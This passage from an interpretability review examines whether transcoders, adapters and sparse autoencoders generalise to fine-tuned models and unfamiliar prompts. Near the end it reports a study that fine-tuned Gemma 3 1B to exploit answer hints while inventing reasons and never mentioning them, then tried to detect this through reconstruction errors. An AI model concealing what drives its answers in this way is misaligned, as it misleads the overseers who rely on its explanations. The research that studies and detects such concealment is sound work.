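Fine-tuning is a harder test than new text because it changes the model being explained. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) took a model that writes long chains of reasoning and replaced its MLPs with those of the base model it was fine-tuned from, leaving everything else unchanged. A transcoder that copied the base model's MLPs perfectly would have the same effect. The hybrid's most likely token matched the reasoning model's 71.5% of the time, but the hybrid showed little sign of the long reasoning.

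Their alternative is to keep the base MLPs and train a transcoder, called an adapter, to supply only the difference:

reasoning model's MLP output ≈ base MLP output + adapter output

| MLPs used in the reasoning model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| With an adapter, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| With an adapter, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Base MLPs fine-tuned on the adapters' training data | 8.5% |

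The adapters learned from transcripts written by a reasoning model other than the target. Ordinary MLPs fine-tuned on the same transcripts still had an error of 8.5%, so the mismatched data, not the transcoder's form, probably caused most of the best adapter's 9.2% error. For a larger pair of models, where the target itself wrote the transcripts, the adapters nearly matched the target's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. However, an adapter explains only what fine-tuning changed, and the base MLPs remain as unreadable as before.

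Milder fine-tuning may do less damage. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Autoencoders trained on the base version also worked well in the version tuned to follow instructions, except at the deepest layer. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to transcoders, which have to compute what the MLP does with a state rather than just reproduce the state.

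Replacement models can also do very well on a narrow set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model's most likely token matched that of its 0.6-billion-parameter target 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that a poor surrogate cannot explain why one kind of circuit is absent at this size, but this conclusion is too strong. A surrogate can produce the right token by skipping a step, as the cross-layer transcoder did in the Boolean network, so the circuit might be missing only from the surrogate.

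Even a readable feature may not keep its meaning on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) uses one dataset to choose autoencoder features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Their performance on other datasets varied greatly, and only a few matched a simple linear probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar features. This result may be more worrying, because unusual prompts often combine ordinary elements in unusual ways.

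Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that behaviour on other data is hard to predict from surrogates such as transcoders, because their mathematical form differs from the network's. Their own method splits a small language model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. With every piece active, the surrogate is identical to the original model, so the two match on any input. An explanation of one prompt uses only a few pieces, however, and the method could select the wrong ones on an unfamiliar prompt. To guard against this, training removes the supposedly unnecessary pieces in whatever combination changes the output most, and penalises that change.

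### Which failures a user can see

A distilled tree assigns every input to a leaf without flagging unfamiliar inputs, so a user can discover a wrong prediction only by also running the target. LIME reports how well its linear model fits the samples, but a dishonest developer can control the target's answers on those samples, so the fit can look good even when the explanation is false.

A user of transcoders can compare their reconstruction with the real MLP outputs on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The local replacement model still matched Claude's output exactly, as it does on every prompt, so comparing outputs would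 not have revealed the failure shown by the error nodes.

Small errors are less informative. In the Boolean network, a user could detect the simplified lookup table's mistake from its error on the unusual input with a = 2, but its error is zero on the ordinary inputs, where its mechanism is just as wrong. A small error also doesn't guarantee that an input resembles the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) finds that autoencoders trained on handwritten digits sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar images well, depending partly on the random initialization. Transcoders have a different task, but their training doesn't ensure large errors on unfamiliar text.

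Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used reconstruction errors to look for changes in a fine-tuned model. They trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing reasons for its answers. The fine-tuned model answered correctly 98% of the time with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned the hints. They then ran cross-layer transcoders made for the original Gemma on the fine-tuned model. Based on the errors, they concluded that fine-tuning had added computation in layers 20–23. That is plausible, but a layer's error can also rise because changes in earlier layers give it unfamiliar inputs.

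The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar regard this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever their content. But the part of the signal specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change from fine-tuning, so the correlation could be high even if the model handled the two kinds of hint differently. They acknowledge that the transcoders could not distinguish hint use from harmless changes in format.
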